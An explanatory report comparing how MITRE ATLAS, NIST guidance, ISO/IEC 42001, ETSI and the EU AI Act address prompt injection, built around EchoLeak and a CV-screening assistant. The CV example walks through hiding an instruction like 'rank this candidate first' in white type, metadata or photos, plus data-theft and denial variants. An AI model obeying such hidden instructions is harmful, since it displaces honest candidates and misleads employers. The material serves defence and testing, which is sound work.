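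Microsoft rated the vulnerability, CVE-2025-32711, as critical, with a score of 9.3 out of 10 on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System. It fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, so customers had nothing to install, and published the advisory on 11 June. Microsoft found no evidence that anyone had used the attack against a real victim.

Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case in which someone weaponised prompt injection to extract data from a production AI system. This is true of the researchers' demonstration, but MITRE more cautiously records it as an exercise. MITRE divides it into 12 steps, from the researchers writing the prompt to the harm a real attack could have caused. The prompt injection is the seventh step.

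The later steps are easier to stop. An attacker can reword an email indefinitely, but the data could leave only if the employee's software requested an outside address. Blocking every such request would have stopped this attack whatever the email said. Reddy and Gujral also recommend separating trusted from untrusted text. They suggest putting the untrusted text between special tags and instructing the model not to obey anything inside them, but Ye and colleagues' experiments suggest that tags alone may not be enough.

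### The CV attack step by step

The same method works for the CV-screening assistant. The table follows the white line from the applicant's computer to its effect on someone else.

| Step | ATLAS technique | Tactic | Mitigations in ATLAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| The applicant writes an instruction for the assistant | LLM Prompt Crafting (T0065) | Resource Development | None |
| The applicant puts it in white type | LLM Prompt Obfuscation (T0068) | Defense Evasion | Guardrails, red team |
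| The applicant uploads the CV to the careers page | Prompt Infiltration via Public-Facing Application (T0093) | Initial Access | None |
| The assistant reads the CV and follows the instruction | LLM Prompt Injection: Indirect (T0051.001) | Execution | The seven for T0051 |
| The assistant sends an interview invitation, if it has an email tool | AI Agent Tool Invocation (T0053) | Privilege Escalation | Permissions, human approval, tool restrictions and others |
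| A better-qualified applicant misses an interview | External Harms: User Harm (T0048.003) | Impact | None |

The employer can't prevent the upload because it needs to accept CVs from strangers. Comparing the extracted text with the visible page helps only at the second step, which an applicant can skip.

If the assistant only produces scores, the attack has no tool step and goes straight from the injection to the harm. Nearly all the mitigations that limit damage at the tool step therefore don't apply. MITRE's human-approval mitigation covers agents' actions, and a score isn't an action in that sense, so the employer must add its own check of the rankings at this point.

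The table would need another row, for RAG poisoning, if the vendor kept old CVs in a searchable collection. A recruiter filling a different post months later might retrieve the same CV, and the hidden line would enter a new prompt. Deleting the original application from the careers page might not remove the stored copy.

### Using ATLAS

A deployer can use a table like this as a threat model, an account of who might attack a system, how, and with what result. Thoughtworks' *MITRE ATLAS* (2026) reports that without a shared vocabulary, teams often overlook security risks or treat them as a box-ticking exercise. The employer and vendor could use the technique numbers to agree on who handles each step, and the vendor might reuse the table in its conformity file. MITRE provides a web application, ATLAS Navigator, for annotating the full matrix.

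The employer can then turn the threat model into a test plan. For indirect injection, MITRE advises red teams to place controlled malicious instructions in content the system will read. The employer could make several copies of a fictional CV, each with a harmless test instruction in white text, visible text, the photograph or the file's metadata, and compare their scores with the original's. MITRE recommends setting success criteria and stopping conditions beforehand, and turning confirmed failures into tests that the team repeats after each change. MITRE (2026) is also developing playbooks for simulating attacks on AI systems. The initial scenarios include prompt injection against organisations' chatbots, and the supporting code lets testers choose the model.

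To detect attacks, the employer needs records of the text the assistant received, the score it gave and any tools it used. If someone later discovers a new way of hiding text, the employer can search old applications for it. The vendor may hold most of these records, so the employer should arrange access before it needs them.

### What ATLAS leaves open

ATLAS sets no requirements, so organisations can't comply with it. It also doesn't rank techniques by risk. MITRE tells red teams to prioritise attacks by their likelihood and severity for the system in question, which leaves that judgement to each organisation. ATLAS doesn't set a pass mark either, so if two of 100 test CVs raise their scores, the organisation has to decide whether that's acceptable.

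ATLAS also lists mitigations without comparing their effectiveness. An instruction telling the model to distrust CVs appears alongside validation by separate software, although the instruction works only if the model obeys it. A company could adopt all seven mitigations for T0051 and still have an assistant that is easy to fool.

ATLAS can include only attacks that someone has discovered and reported, and it can take a long time to add them. MITRE added the EchoLeak case study in June 2026, a year after the public disclosure. The last ten case studies in the July release are all exercises by researchers, and seven of them involve prompt injection. They show that the attacks work, but researchers tend to choose well-known products and striking results such as stolen data. A job applicant who quietly gains a few places in a ranking by using hidden text is much less likely to appear in ATLAS,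 so an employer should also base its plans on the hidden text it finds in the job applications it receives.

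## NIST: voluntary risk management and security controls

Like MITRE, NIST leaves the employer to decide how many successful attacks are acceptable, but it offers a method for making and recording that decision. The AI Risk Management Framework, which NIST released in January 2023, describes results an organisation should achieve and lets it choose how to achieve them. According to NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* page, the agency intends the framework for voluntary use and developed it through a consensus process, with public drafts and workshops.

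### The case for leaving the method open

NIST published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023, eight weeks after ChatGPT's release. One of the framework's outcomes is that an organisation evaluates and documents its AI system's security and resilience. This applies to a 2026 agent as well as it did to a 2023 image classifier, whereas a rule from the same month that prescribed a particular filter would probably be useless by now.

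NIST could not have prescribed a reliable fix for prompt injection, because nobody has one. The choice of safeguards also depends on the use. A furniture shop can tolerate a chatbot that occasionally goes off topic, but a hospital needs to prevent its assistant from following instructions in a stranger's email.

Many affected companies prefer this approach. In January 2026, NIST asked how it should address agent security. The Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) reports that the most common answer was to extend its existing frameworks rather than build a new regime. Amazon and Microsoft, which have an interest in avoiding new rules, took this view, but so did CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

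The drawback of general outcomes is that an organisation can satisfy them with poor work. On a literal reading, ten hurried test prompts and a one-page memo would count as evaluating and documenting security.

### Govern, Map, Measure, Manage

The framework has four functions:

- **Govern:** the organisation sets its policies, decides who is responsible for what, and agrees how to deal with suppliers.
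- **Map:** it works out what the system is for, whom it affects and what could go wrong.
- **Measure:** it tests for the risks it has mapped and tracks them.
- **Manage:** it decides what to do about each risk, then monitors the system and responds to failures.

NIST divides these into 72 short outcomes. Govern applies across the other three functions, and an organisation should revisit all four as the system or its use changes.

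"Secure and resilient" is one of the framework's seven characteristics of trustworthy AI. A secure system keeps information confidential, intact and available by preventing unauthorised access and use. A resilient one withstands unexpected events, or at least fails safely. The framework mentions adversarial examples, data poisoning (tampering with a model's training data) and the theft of models or data as common security concerns. It doesn't mention prompt injection, a term coined only about four months before the framework was published.

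The CV attack doesn't fit these definitions perfectly. The applicant has permission to upload a CV and never gains access to anything else, yet the ranking is no longer sound. The attack therefore also bears on two of the other characteristics, whether a system is valid and reliable and whether it is fair.

NIST is revising the framework. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. None of those changes concerns prompt injection. In April 2026, NIST also released a concept note for a version aimed at operators of critical infrastructure.

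### Where NIST names the attack

NIST addressed prompt injection in its Generative AI Profile (AI 600-1), published in July 2024. A profile adapts a general framework to a particular technology or sector. This one covers 12 risks and suggests just over 200 actions. It lists prompt injection under information security, describes it as changing a system's input so that the system behaves in unintended ways, and distinguishes direct from indirect injection.

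The relevant actions come under Measure 2.7, which covers evaluating security and resilience. Action MS-2.7-007 is to red-team the system against several kinds of attack, including prompt injection. Other actions are to choose metrics that reflect how well the security measures work, to check regularly that the measures are still effective, and to measure how often the organisation carries out recommendations from security checks. The Profile doesn't specify how many attacks a red team should try or what result is good enough.

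NIST's taxonomy of attacks, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (AI 100-2e2025; Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), describes the attack itself more exactly. It calls an injection direct when the system's main user supplies the text and indirect when a third party does. The applicant's hidden line is therefore indirect, because the recruiter is the main user of the CV assistant. The taxonomy classes a jailbreak as a direct attack, although an indirect attacker can use the same techniques.

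The taxonomy compares prompt injection to SQL injection, a comparison David C warned against, but only to point out that they have a similar cause. It doesn't suggest that a similar remedy exists.

Vassilev and colleagues classify indirect injections by whether the attacker wants to damage the system's availability, its integrity or someone's privacy. The white line in the CV is an attack on integrity, but a CV could also contain an attack on availability, such as an instruction to perform an endless task before scoring anyone, which might hold up the whole batch. If the assistant can open web addresses, a CV could also contain an attack on privacy, such as an instruction to send other applicants' details to an outside site. An employer that tests only for changes in rank would miss both of these attacks.

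### How far defences go

Vassilev and colleagues review the familiar defences against indirect injection: training the model to favour trusted sources, detecting suspicious text, and filtering or marking untrusted input. They write that these defences "do not offer full protection against all attacker techniques".

Many detectors are themselves language models, so an attacker can target them too, and a detector may fail on the same inputs as the model it protects. A second model therefore adds less protection than if the two failed independently.

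The taxonomy also cites a theoretical result that if a model has any probability of behaving in an undesired way, some prompt will trigger that behaviour. Training a model to obey hidden instructions less often would therefore leave it open to attack unless the probability fell to zero. In June 2026, NIST (2026) announced a proof that extends Kurt Gödel's reasoning about the limits of mathematics to AI. The agency presents the proof as support for continually monitoring and updating AI systems.

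Vassilev and colleagues still favour testing before release, because it can prevent many attacks and make the rest harder to carry out. But they suggest that organisations may need other measures if they trust a model with high-stakes decisions. One is to design systems on the assumption that some attacks will succeed, as OWASP advises. For example, a system can use several models with different permissions, or let a model interact with untrusted sources only through a narrow interface.

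The vendor could apply this to the CV assistant. One model would read each CV and fill in a fixed form with fields for years of experience, qualifications and languages. A second model would rank the forms without seeing the CVs. A hidden line in a CV could still make the first model enter "20" for years of experience. But an instruction to rank the candidate first couldn't reach the second model, provided that the form accepted only numbers and choices from a list. The drawback is that the ranking would ignore anything without a field, such as an unusual career.

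According to the taxonomy, optimising a system to resist attack may make it less accurate and less fair. In hiring, for example, a detector that rejects every CV with hidden text would also reject people who unknowingly used a template containing some. Vassilev and colleagues advise measuring properties such as resistance to attack, accuracy and fairness together when judging a new defence.

In November 2026, Hamin (2026) and four co-authors, including Vassilev, released a draft of the next edition, with comments due by 18 December. NIST (2026) says the draft focuses on attacks on agents and adds a separate index of those attacks.

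### From outcomes to specific controls

NIST has begun to turn these general outcomes into more specific guidance. Its draft Cyber AI Profile, IR 8596, builds on the Cybersecurity Framework, a voluntary guide that many companies already use for computer security. The preliminary draft, which was open for comment until 30 January 2026, covers securing AI systems, using AI for defence, and defending against attackers who use AI. Only the first directly concerns the CV assistant. Inside Privacy's *NIST Publishes Preliminary Draft of Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence* describes its outcomes as flexible enough for organisations with either new or mature security programmes. The draft therefore helps a security team set priorities but leaves the team to work out the details.

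Control overlays should be more specific. SP 800-53 is NIST's catalogue of security and privacy controls for all kinds of information systems, and an overlay selects controls from it for a particular use and adds guidance on applying them. NIST's August 2025 announcement, *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel*, describes an overlay as a "fully-specified" set of controls.

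AI systems need this extra guidance because some existing controls are harder to apply to them than others. A developer can apply AC-6, which requires least privilege, to an AI assistant much as to any other program. SI-10 requires a system to check that its inputs are valid, for example by checking their length, format and permitted values. Such checks can validate a date of birth, but they would not catch "rank this candidate first" in a CV, because a CV is free text and the instruction is a valid English sentence. An overlay for language models would have to define valid input for such cases or refer the developer to other controls.

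NIST has proposed overlays for five uses: language-model assistants, predictive AI, single agents, groups of agents, and AI development. On 20 October 2026, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* page listed the concept paper and an annotated outline for predictive AI, but no finished overlay for language models or agents. In the outline, dated January 2026, NIST (2026) planned two documents, one on the general method (IR 8605) and one on predictive AI (IR 8605A).

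The predictive overlay may not cover the employer's assistant. The assistant produces a score, as a predictive system does, but it relies on a language model and is therefore vulnerable to instructions in the text it reads. The planned overlay for assistants looks like a better match.

The project was called COSAiS, for Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems, until October, when NIST renamed it COSIS. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) had announced an executive order of 29 September that replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" as the government's term. NIST did not alter documents it had already issued, so a search for current guidance should include both "AI" and "SI".

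### Agents and their identities

NIST's work on agents is at an earlier stage. In January, its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which also ran experiments on hijacking agents, issued the *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026). The request asked how to measure and improve the security of systems that act autonomously. It did not seek general information on chatbots or retrieval systems that take no autonomous action, as Hansen reported for the news site MeriTalk. A CV assistant that only returns scores would fall outside the request, but one that also emails rejections would probably fall within it.

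*Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026) reports wide agreement among respondents that agents bring new threats and that security concerns are holding back their adoption. Respondents thought established security principles still applied but needed adapting. They asked the government for implementation guidance, help sharing information, and standards.

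NIST staff have since started a series of articles on how agents should identify themselves and obtain authority to act. It includes *Back to the Future* (Fisher, 2026), published in August, and *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), published in October. Identity matters for prompt injection because many assistants act through their users' accounts. If the CV assistant sends an email from the recruiter's account, the log may list only the recruiter as the sender. If the assistant had its own identity, it could have narrower permissions than the recruiter, and an investigator could tell their actions apart. A separate identity would not stop a hidden line in a CV from raising the applicant's score.

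### Applying the framework to the CV assistant

Suppose the employer expects 500 applications and will interview the ten highest-ranked candidates. It works through the four functions before switching the assistant on.

Under Govern, the employer puts one person in charge of the assistant, with authority to suspend it. That person needs the vendor's help, so the contract should let the employer run its own tests. It should also require the vendor to announce any change of model, because a new model could respond differently to the same CV.

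Under Map, the employer lists every route by which an applicant's text reaches the model and everyone a wrong ranking could harm. It also estimates how often attacks are likely. At the rates Zhang and colleagues found, about five of 500 CVs would contain hidden injections, and fewer than one CV in 1,000 would contain an explicit command. Commands in plain view would add to these numbers.

The employer should also set its risk tolerance, the amount of risk it will accept, at this stage. For example, it might decide that no more than one in 50 test CVs may enter the top ten because of a planted instruction. If it waits for the test results, it can choose a limit that the assistant has already met.

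Under the Measure function, the organization makes 50 fictional CVs that would normally rank well below tenth place. It adds an instruction to each: ten in white type, ten in tiny type, ten in the photograph, ten in the file's metadata and ten in plain view. Three CVs with white type and one with visible text reach the top ten, so the assistant fails the test.

Under Manage, the employer can reduce the risk, transfer it, accept it or stop using the assistant. A clause that makes the vendor pay for any losses could transfer the risk, but it wouldn't give a displaced candidate an interview. The employer instead asks the vendor to compare the extracted text with the visible page. In a second test, the three CVs with white type don't reach the top ten, but the one with visible text still does.

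One in 50 is within the limit. But applicants choose their own method, and the visible instruction worked in one of the ten CVs that used it. The employer should therefore set a limit for each method as well as for the whole test. It might also have a recruiter read every shortlisted CV in full to look for such instructions.

| Function | What the employer decides or does | Record |
|---|---|---|
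| Govern | Who may suspend the assistant, and what the vendor must allow | Signed policy and contract clauses |
| Map | Where applicants' text enters, whom an error could harm, and how much risk is tolerable | System description and dated statement of risk tolerance |
| Measure | How often each kind of planted instruction works | Test report with the model version, every attempt and anything left untested |
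| Manage | Whether to fix, restrict, accept or stop | Signed decision, statement of residual risk and incident log |

These records let someone else check whether the employer moved its limit after seeing the results, and the employer can compare them with the next test when the vendor changes the model. They don't make the assistant safer by themselves. An employer that also wants to follow ISO/IEC 42001 can reuse some of them, using published mappings between NIST's guidance and that standard.

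### How voluntary guidance gains force

The taxonomy includes a notice that it creates no legal standard, requirement or defence, but other institutions can give NIST's guidance legal or commercial weight.

Procurement is the most direct way to make NIST's voluntary guidance binding. US federal agencies must already protect their systems with controls from SP 800-53, and FedRAMP, the programme that authorises cloud services for federal use, has long based its requirements on the same catalogue. A finished overlay for language models could therefore reach vendors through a familiar process. A private buyer could achieve something similar by contract, requiring the vendor to carry out action MS-2.7-007 before each major release, include indirect injection among the attacks, and hand over the results. That would be far easier to enforce than a promise to be "aligned with NIST", since NIST doesn't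 certify anyone against the framework.

Some states offer a legal defence to companies that follow NIST's guidance. The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, protects a company that discovers its own violation through an internal review, if it substantially complies with the Generative AI Profile or another recognised framework. The act refers to the Profile's most recent version, so a revision by NIST could change what a company needs to do to qualify. But the act mainly prohibits deliberate misuse, such as deploying AI with the intent to discriminate unlawfully, so an employer whose assistant followed a hidden instruction would seldom need the defence.

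Colorado's AI Act, as first passed in 2024, was more relevant to the CV case because it required deployers of high-risk systems, including those used in hiring, to run a risk-management programme. It named NIST's framework and ISO/IEC 42001 as standards for judging that programme. Legislators later postponed the act's start date, so employers should check the current text.

Ohio has applied the same idea to ordinary cybersecurity since 2018. A business there has a defence to some data breach lawsuits if its security programme reasonably conforms to a recognised framework, such as SP 800-53. This defence wouldn't help the employer either, because a manipulated ranking is not a data breach.

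Guidance can also influence courts and regulators even when no statute requires them to consider it. Crowell & Moring's *NIST Releases Draft Framework for AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment*, a law firm's note to clients, suggests that the Cyber AI Profile, which is still a draft, could become a de facto benchmark for regulators, federal agencies and plaintiffs. A company that had ignored well-known federal advice on prompt injection might struggle to argue that it had taken reasonable care.

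### Who should choose the risk tolerance?

The employer in the example chose a limit of one in 50, but it could have chosen one in five and still followed the framework. Critics of voluntary guidance can fairly object to that. The employer loses little when a cheat displaces an honest candidate, because it still has ten plausible people to interview. Most of the harm falls on the candidate pushed down to eleventh place, who had no say in the limit.

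Vassilev and colleagues decline to recommend a risk tolerance because the right level depends so heavily on the application. NIST's framework adds that laws, policies and social norms can influence tolerance, and that trying to eliminate risk entirely can divert effort from the risks that matter most. A single figure would also be hard to interpret, because an assistant that resists 98% of attacks copied from the internet may do much worse against an applicant who has studied it.

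The framework does set some limits. It advises organisations to consider harm to people outside them and to seek those people's views. Where a risk is unacceptable, for instance because severe harm is already occurring, the framework says development and deployment should stop until the organisation can manage the risk, but the organisation itself judges whether a risk is unacceptable.

NIST gives convincing reasons against setting one risk limit for every AI system. Those reasons are much weaker as a defence of letting each employer choose its own limit privately, because a limit written for hiring could account for the context that NIST considers so important. NIST cannot impose such a limit, but a legislature could. Until one does, an employer could publish its risk tolerance and have it approved by someone who gains nothing from faster hiring, such as a staff representative.

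## ISO/IEC 42001: a certified management process

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023. The standard leaves many of the same decisions to the organisation as NIST's framework does, including how much risk to accept. Organisations that adopt NIST's framework judge for themselves whether they have followed it, but under ISO/IEC 42001 an outside auditor can check that the organisation made those decisions and acted on them.

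### The case for auditing the process

Attackers find new methods faster than committees can write standards. Work on ISO/IEC 27090, which covers security threats to AI systems, began in 2022, and the standard came out in October 2026, according to *ISO/IEC 27090*, a page by the consultancy ISO27001security. In its blog post *AI security standard 27090*, the consultancy attributes such delays to the effort of getting everyone involved to agree. During those four years, Aim Labs showed that one email could make Copilot leak data, and SafeBreach's researchers wrote injections that took effect in a later turn of the conversation.

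A requirement to keep looking for threats doesn't go out of date in the same way. A vendor with a working process could have assessed either attack within weeks of its disclosure, without waiting for ISO to revise the standard. One audit can also serve all of a vendor's customers, few of whom could afford to inspect the vendor themselves.

A company can follow a careful process and still reach a bad decision, especially when someone else would suffer the harm. ISO/IEC 42001 partly addresses this by requiring the company to consider people outside it.

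### From risk assessment to statement of applicability

The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Management System* (2024) reproduces ISO/IEC 42001 unchanged. Its requirements are in clauses 4 to 10. The organisation decides which activities its management system covers (clause 4). Top management sets an AI policy and assigns responsibilities (clause 5). The organisation plans how to handle risks (clause 6), provides competent staff and keeps records (clause 7), and carries out the plan (clause 8). It monitors the results and audits itself (clause 9), and corrects what went wrong (clause 10).

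Clause 6, which matters most for prompt injection, requires the organisation to set criteria that separate acceptable risks from unacceptable ones. For each risk, the organisation assesses the possible consequences and, where applicable, the realistic likelihood, then compares the result with its criteria. It chooses controls, and a designated manager approves the treatment plan and accepts the residual risk. The organisation must repeat the assessment at planned intervals and when anything significant changes.

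The AI system impact assessment concentrates on people outside the organisation, covering what the system's deployment, intended use and foreseeable misuse could do to individuals, groups and societies. The accompanying guidance includes effects on people's "life opportunities", which a hiring tool plainly has. The organisation must take the findings into account in its risk assessment, so the vendor of the CV assistant has to consider both its own lost sales and the candidate whom a cheat pushes down to eleventh place. The standard doesn't prescribe how much weight that candidate's interests should get.

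Annex A contains 38 reference controls in nine areas, such as policy, data and suppliers. An organisation compares its own controls with this list to make sure it hasn't missed a necessary one. It can leave out controls it doesn't need and add others, including measures from OWASP or ATLAS. The statement of applicability records which controls the organisation considers necessary and justifies each inclusion or exclusion.

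### Where prompt injection would enter

ISO/IEC 42001 never mentions prompt injection. Annex B, which explains how to implement the controls, twice gives the same three examples of security threats specific to AI: data poisoning, model stealing (copying a model without permission) and model inversion (working out private training data from a model's output). These attacks corrupt or extract the training data or the model, whereas a prompt injection hidden in a CV does neither.

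Annex B does describe its examples as "not limited to" those three. The general duty to assess risks also covers any attack that could keep the organisation from meeting its AI objectives. If fair ranking is one of the vendor's objectives, its assessment should include prompt injection. Several Annex A controls then apply.

| Control | What the organisation must do | What the CV vendor would need to decide |
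|---|---|---|
| Verification and validation (A.6.2.4) | Define tests and the criteria for using them | How many planted instructions may change a score before it withholds a release |
| Operation and monitoring (A.6.2.6) | Define how it will monitor, repair, update and support the system | Who watches for new attacks and fixes the assistant after one |
| Event logs (A.6.2.8) | Keep logs at least while the system is in use | Whether to keep the extracted text behind each score |
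| Suppliers (A.10.3) | Establish a process to ensure that its use of suppliers fits its own approach to responsible AI | What to do when the model supplier changes the model |

Intended use (A.9.4) matters more to the employer, which must use the assistant as its documentation describes. If the vendor's instructions call for a recruiter to review every rejection, an employer that sends rejections automatically is not following the intended use.

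Annex B also mentions that some performance assessments may require deliberately introducing erroneous or spurious data. A fictional CV with a planted instruction would be an example. But an organisation doesn't have to explain in its statement of applicability why it ignored Annex B guidance, so this remark doesn't oblige the vendor to run such a test.

### An audit of the CV assistant

Suppose the vendor applies for certification. Its risk register, which lists and rates its risks, includes the entry "Text in a CV instructs the assistant to raise the applicant's score." The vendor rates the likelihood as high because Zhang and colleagues found hidden injections in real CVs and a busy customer processes thousands of CVs. It rates the consequence as serious because a qualified person could lose an interview.

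The vendor chooses two controls. Its software compares the extracted text with the visible page, and its staff test every release with 100 fictional CVs that contain planted instructions. If more than two of the 100 gain ten points or more, the vendor postpones the release. The statement of applicability lists the test under verification and validation.

An auditor would start with the documents. Matt Davies of SureCloud, which sells compliance software, writes in *ISO 42001 Annex A Controls* that companies often have a strong AI policy but mark half of Annex A "not applicable" without evidence. The vendor being audited has its paperwork in order, so the auditor next checks whether staff follow it.

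The vendor released 12 versions during the year, and the auditor asks for the test reports on four. The vendor has complete reports for three but none for the fourth, which replaced a language model with a newer one from the same supplier. An engineer explains that the team treated the replacement as a routine configuration change.

That is a nonconformity, meaning a failure to meet a requirement. The vendor skipped a control required by its own plan, and it didn't reassess the risk when it changed the component most likely to affect the result. Clause 10 requires it to correct the problem, find the cause and check for similar cases. It could run the missing test, look for other untested model changes and change its release software to block any version without a report. The vendor would later have to review whether the fix worked.

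The auditor was fairly lucky to find this, because a random sample of four of the 12 releases would include the one faulty release only a third of the time.

The outcome would also have been different if the vendor had set a looser limit, such as allowing 40 of the 100 planted instructions to succeed. If 30 had then succeeded in the test of the new model, the result would have been within the limit. The auditor could have questioned the vendor's reasoning for such a high limit, but ISO/IEC 42001 gives no figure to compare it with.

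### Who checks the certification bodies?

An auditor who had never heard of prompt injection might not notice that a risk register omits it. ISO/IEC 42006 (ISO, 2025) therefore sets requirements for certification bodies, the companies that audit and certify AI management systems. It adds to ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for certifying management systems, which requires a certification body to be impartial, carry out the first audit in two stages, return at least once a year and repeat the full assessment every three years.

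The main addition is a set of competence criteria for certification bodies' staff. BSI's *Requirements for bodies providing audit and certification of artificial intelligence management systems* (2025) explains that these are needed because the market is new. *New international standard sets rules for auditing AI management systems* (2025), from the Estonian standards body EVS, lists ethics, data quality, risk and transparency among the subjects that make AI audits different.

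ISO/IEC 42006 appeared in July 2025, about a year and a half after ISO/IEC 42001, so some organisations may have obtained certificates before then. An employer can ask the vendor whether its certification body now follows ISO/IEC 42006. Even a competent auditor normally reads the vendor's test reports and interviews its staff rather than attacking the assistant themselves.

### What a certificate shows

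A certificate is evidence that an organisation had a working process for finding and treating AI risks at the time of the audit. This has some value to the employer, since a vendor that retests its product after each change is more likely to notice when a new model follows instructions in hidden text. The prospect of another audit also gives the vendor a reason to keep testing.

ISO/IEC 42001 certification does not require a product to meet any set level of resistance to prompt injection. Product certification is separate and has its own standard for certification bodies, ISO/IEC 17065. The certifier would also need product requirements to test against.

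The scope of a certificate can also mislead a buyer. Clause 4 lets the organisation set the boundaries of its management system, so a large software company might certify the division that makes its customer-service chatbot and leave out the one that makes its CV assistant. The employer should therefore read the scope and ask for the statement of applicability, the vendor's limit for successful injections and its latest test report. The standard requires the vendor to make its necessary controls available to interested parties only "as appropriate", so it is safer to require these documents in the contract.

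### Standards with more technical detail

ISO/IEC 27090 does name prompt injection, alongside data poisoning, evasion and model theft. The Serbian standards body's record, *ISO/IEC 27090:2026* (ISS, 2026), gives the standard's publication date as 14 October 2026. According to ISO27001security, the standard covers at least a dozen threats, with about a page on each describing the attack, its consequences, and ways to detect and mitigate it. OWASP reports that its AI Exchange project contributed 70 pages to the standard, so developers who know OWASP's free material will probably recognise much of the advice.

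ISO/IEC 27090 gives guidance rather than requirements, so an organisation can't fail an audit against it. Vendors can use it to fill in their risk registers, and an auditor might reasonably ask why a register omits a threat the standard describes. ISO27001security criticises the standard for concentrating on deliberate attacks and largely disregarding accidents. An innocently used CV template with hidden text would therefore probably fall outside the standard's focus, as it does outside MITRE's definition.

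ISO/IEC 27001, the older and better-known standard for managing information security, aims to preserve the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information. It doesn't mention prompt injection, but its general controls on access, suppliers and logging could limit what a successful injection reaches. It has the same clause structure as ISO/IEC 42001, which recommends using the two together. Organisations can be certified against either standard, but the certificate covers a management system, not a product.

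ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), or EN 304 223, comes closer to regulating the product. ETSI is a European standards body for telecommunications and digital technology. The standard builds on a British government code of practice, and Wired-Gov reported that the government plans to align the code with the standard. The standard's introduction mentions indirect prompt injection, but none of its provisions do. The examples in its threat-modelling provision are data poisoning, model inversion and membership inference (working out whether a particular record was in the training data).

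Several mandatory provisions nevertheless apply to the CV attack:

- Developers and system operators must design the system to withstand adversarial attacks and unexpected inputs. ETSI defines an adversarial attack as an attempt to manipulate a model with specially crafted inputs, which fits the white line.
- They must give the system only the permissions it needs to do its job.
- They must check and sanitise data and inputs, so far as they have access to them.
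- System operators must test the system before deployment, with the developers' support, and log what it and its users do.
- Developers must tell system operators about threats they can't resolve, and the operators must tell the people who use the system.

The last of these suits prompt injection especially well because nobody has a complete fix. The vendor would have to tell the employer that a visible instruction can still raise a score, and the employer would have to tell its recruiters. ETSI also acknowledges that AI systems will carry a higher level of risk even after an organisation applies controls. The requirement to "withstand" attacks therefore can't sensibly mean stopping every one, and the standard doesn't set an acceptable success rate for attacks. A companion document, TS 104 216, explains how to assess whether a system conforms.

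ETSI also asks companies to support "affected entities" after a security incident. It defines these as people and technologies "not directly affected" by AI systems or by decisions based on their output. Read literally, the definition excludes the candidate who loses an interview, which looks like a drafting error.

### No presumption of conformity under the EU AI Act

The vendor can't use its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate to claim a presumption of conformity under the Act, because ISO/IEC 42001 isn't a harmonised standard. According to Adam Leon Smith's *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, the European Commission's AI Office indicated in May 2024 that the standard was not fully aligned with the Act's final text. European standards bodies have since adopted it as EN ISO/IEC 42001:2026 (listed in iTeh Standards' *Information technology*), but a European standard can create the presumption only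 if it is cited in the Official Journal.

The two texts also have different purposes. ISO/IEC 42001 helps any organisation that provides or uses AI to do so responsibly while pursuing its own objectives. Article 17 of the Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to have a quality management system that ensures compliance with the law. The quality management system must include a strategy for regulatory compliance, which covers conformity assessment, the procedure for establishing that an AI system meets the Act's requirements. BSI's *EN 18286 and EU AI Act webinar* (2026) compares Article 17 with existing standards and finds nothing in ISO/IEC 42001 that supplies this strategy.

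CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies, wrote EN 18286 to fill the gap. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as the first published standard in support of the Act. Its structure follows Article 17, and it is meant for organisations that provide AI systems, which here means the vendor rather than the employer. The Commission published the standard's reference in the Official Journal in October 2026, and the standard took effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*.

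A vendor with an ISO/IEC 42001 system can reuse many of its records for EN 18286, such as risk assessments, test reports and corrective actions. It would have to add the compliance strategy and link its procedures to the Act's requirements for each high-risk product. If the vendor follows EN 18286, its quality management system is presumed to conform to Article 17. The vendor must still show that the assistant itself resists attack, which a separate draft standard, prEN 18282, covers.

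## The EU AI Act: a legal duty of resilience

The vendor can pass an audit of its management system even if its CV assistant still follows instructions hidden in white text. Article 15 of the EU AI Act applies to the assistant itself and requires high-risk systems to be resilient against outsiders' attempts to change their output. For recruitment tools, this duty starts on 2 December 2027.

### The case for a binding duty

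An employer that worries about prompt injection can ask the vendor for test results, negotiate a better contract or buy another product. The candidate who drops to eleventh place because another applicant cheated can't do any of this, and the employer has little reason to do it for them.

The European Commission's *AI Act* page makes a similar argument, using hiring as one example. People often can't find out why an AI system reached a decision, so they can't easily tell whether it treated them unfairly. The Commission considers existing law insufficient to address this problem. The legal scholar Nathalie Smuha points out in *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council* that the EU chose binding rules, whereas regulators elsewhere have mostly issued ethics guidelines and recommendations.

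The Act also gives rights to the people a system affects. Eduverse's *Artificial Intelligence Act*, a guide to the amended text, lists a right to complain to a market surveillance authority (the national body that polices products on sale) and a right to an explanation of certain individual decisions. These rights would not help the displaced candidate much without a duty on the provider. An explanation of the candidate's own score would not reveal that someone else's CV contained an instruction, but an authority can demand the vendor's test records.

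Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of security rather than immunity, since nobody has a complete fix, but this makes the duty vague. The EU could have set a maximum success rate for attacks on hiring tools but didn't, so the vendor still chooses its own limit, as it would under NIST's framework or ISO/IEC 42001. Under the Act, however, an authority can reject the vendor's choice and impose a fine.

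### Article 15, paragraph by paragraph

The European Commission's *Article 15* page reproduces the five paragraphs of the article.

Paragraph 1 requires providers to design and develop high-risk systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently in these respects throughout their lifecycle. A vendor that replaces the language model in its assistant therefore can't rely on tests run before the change.

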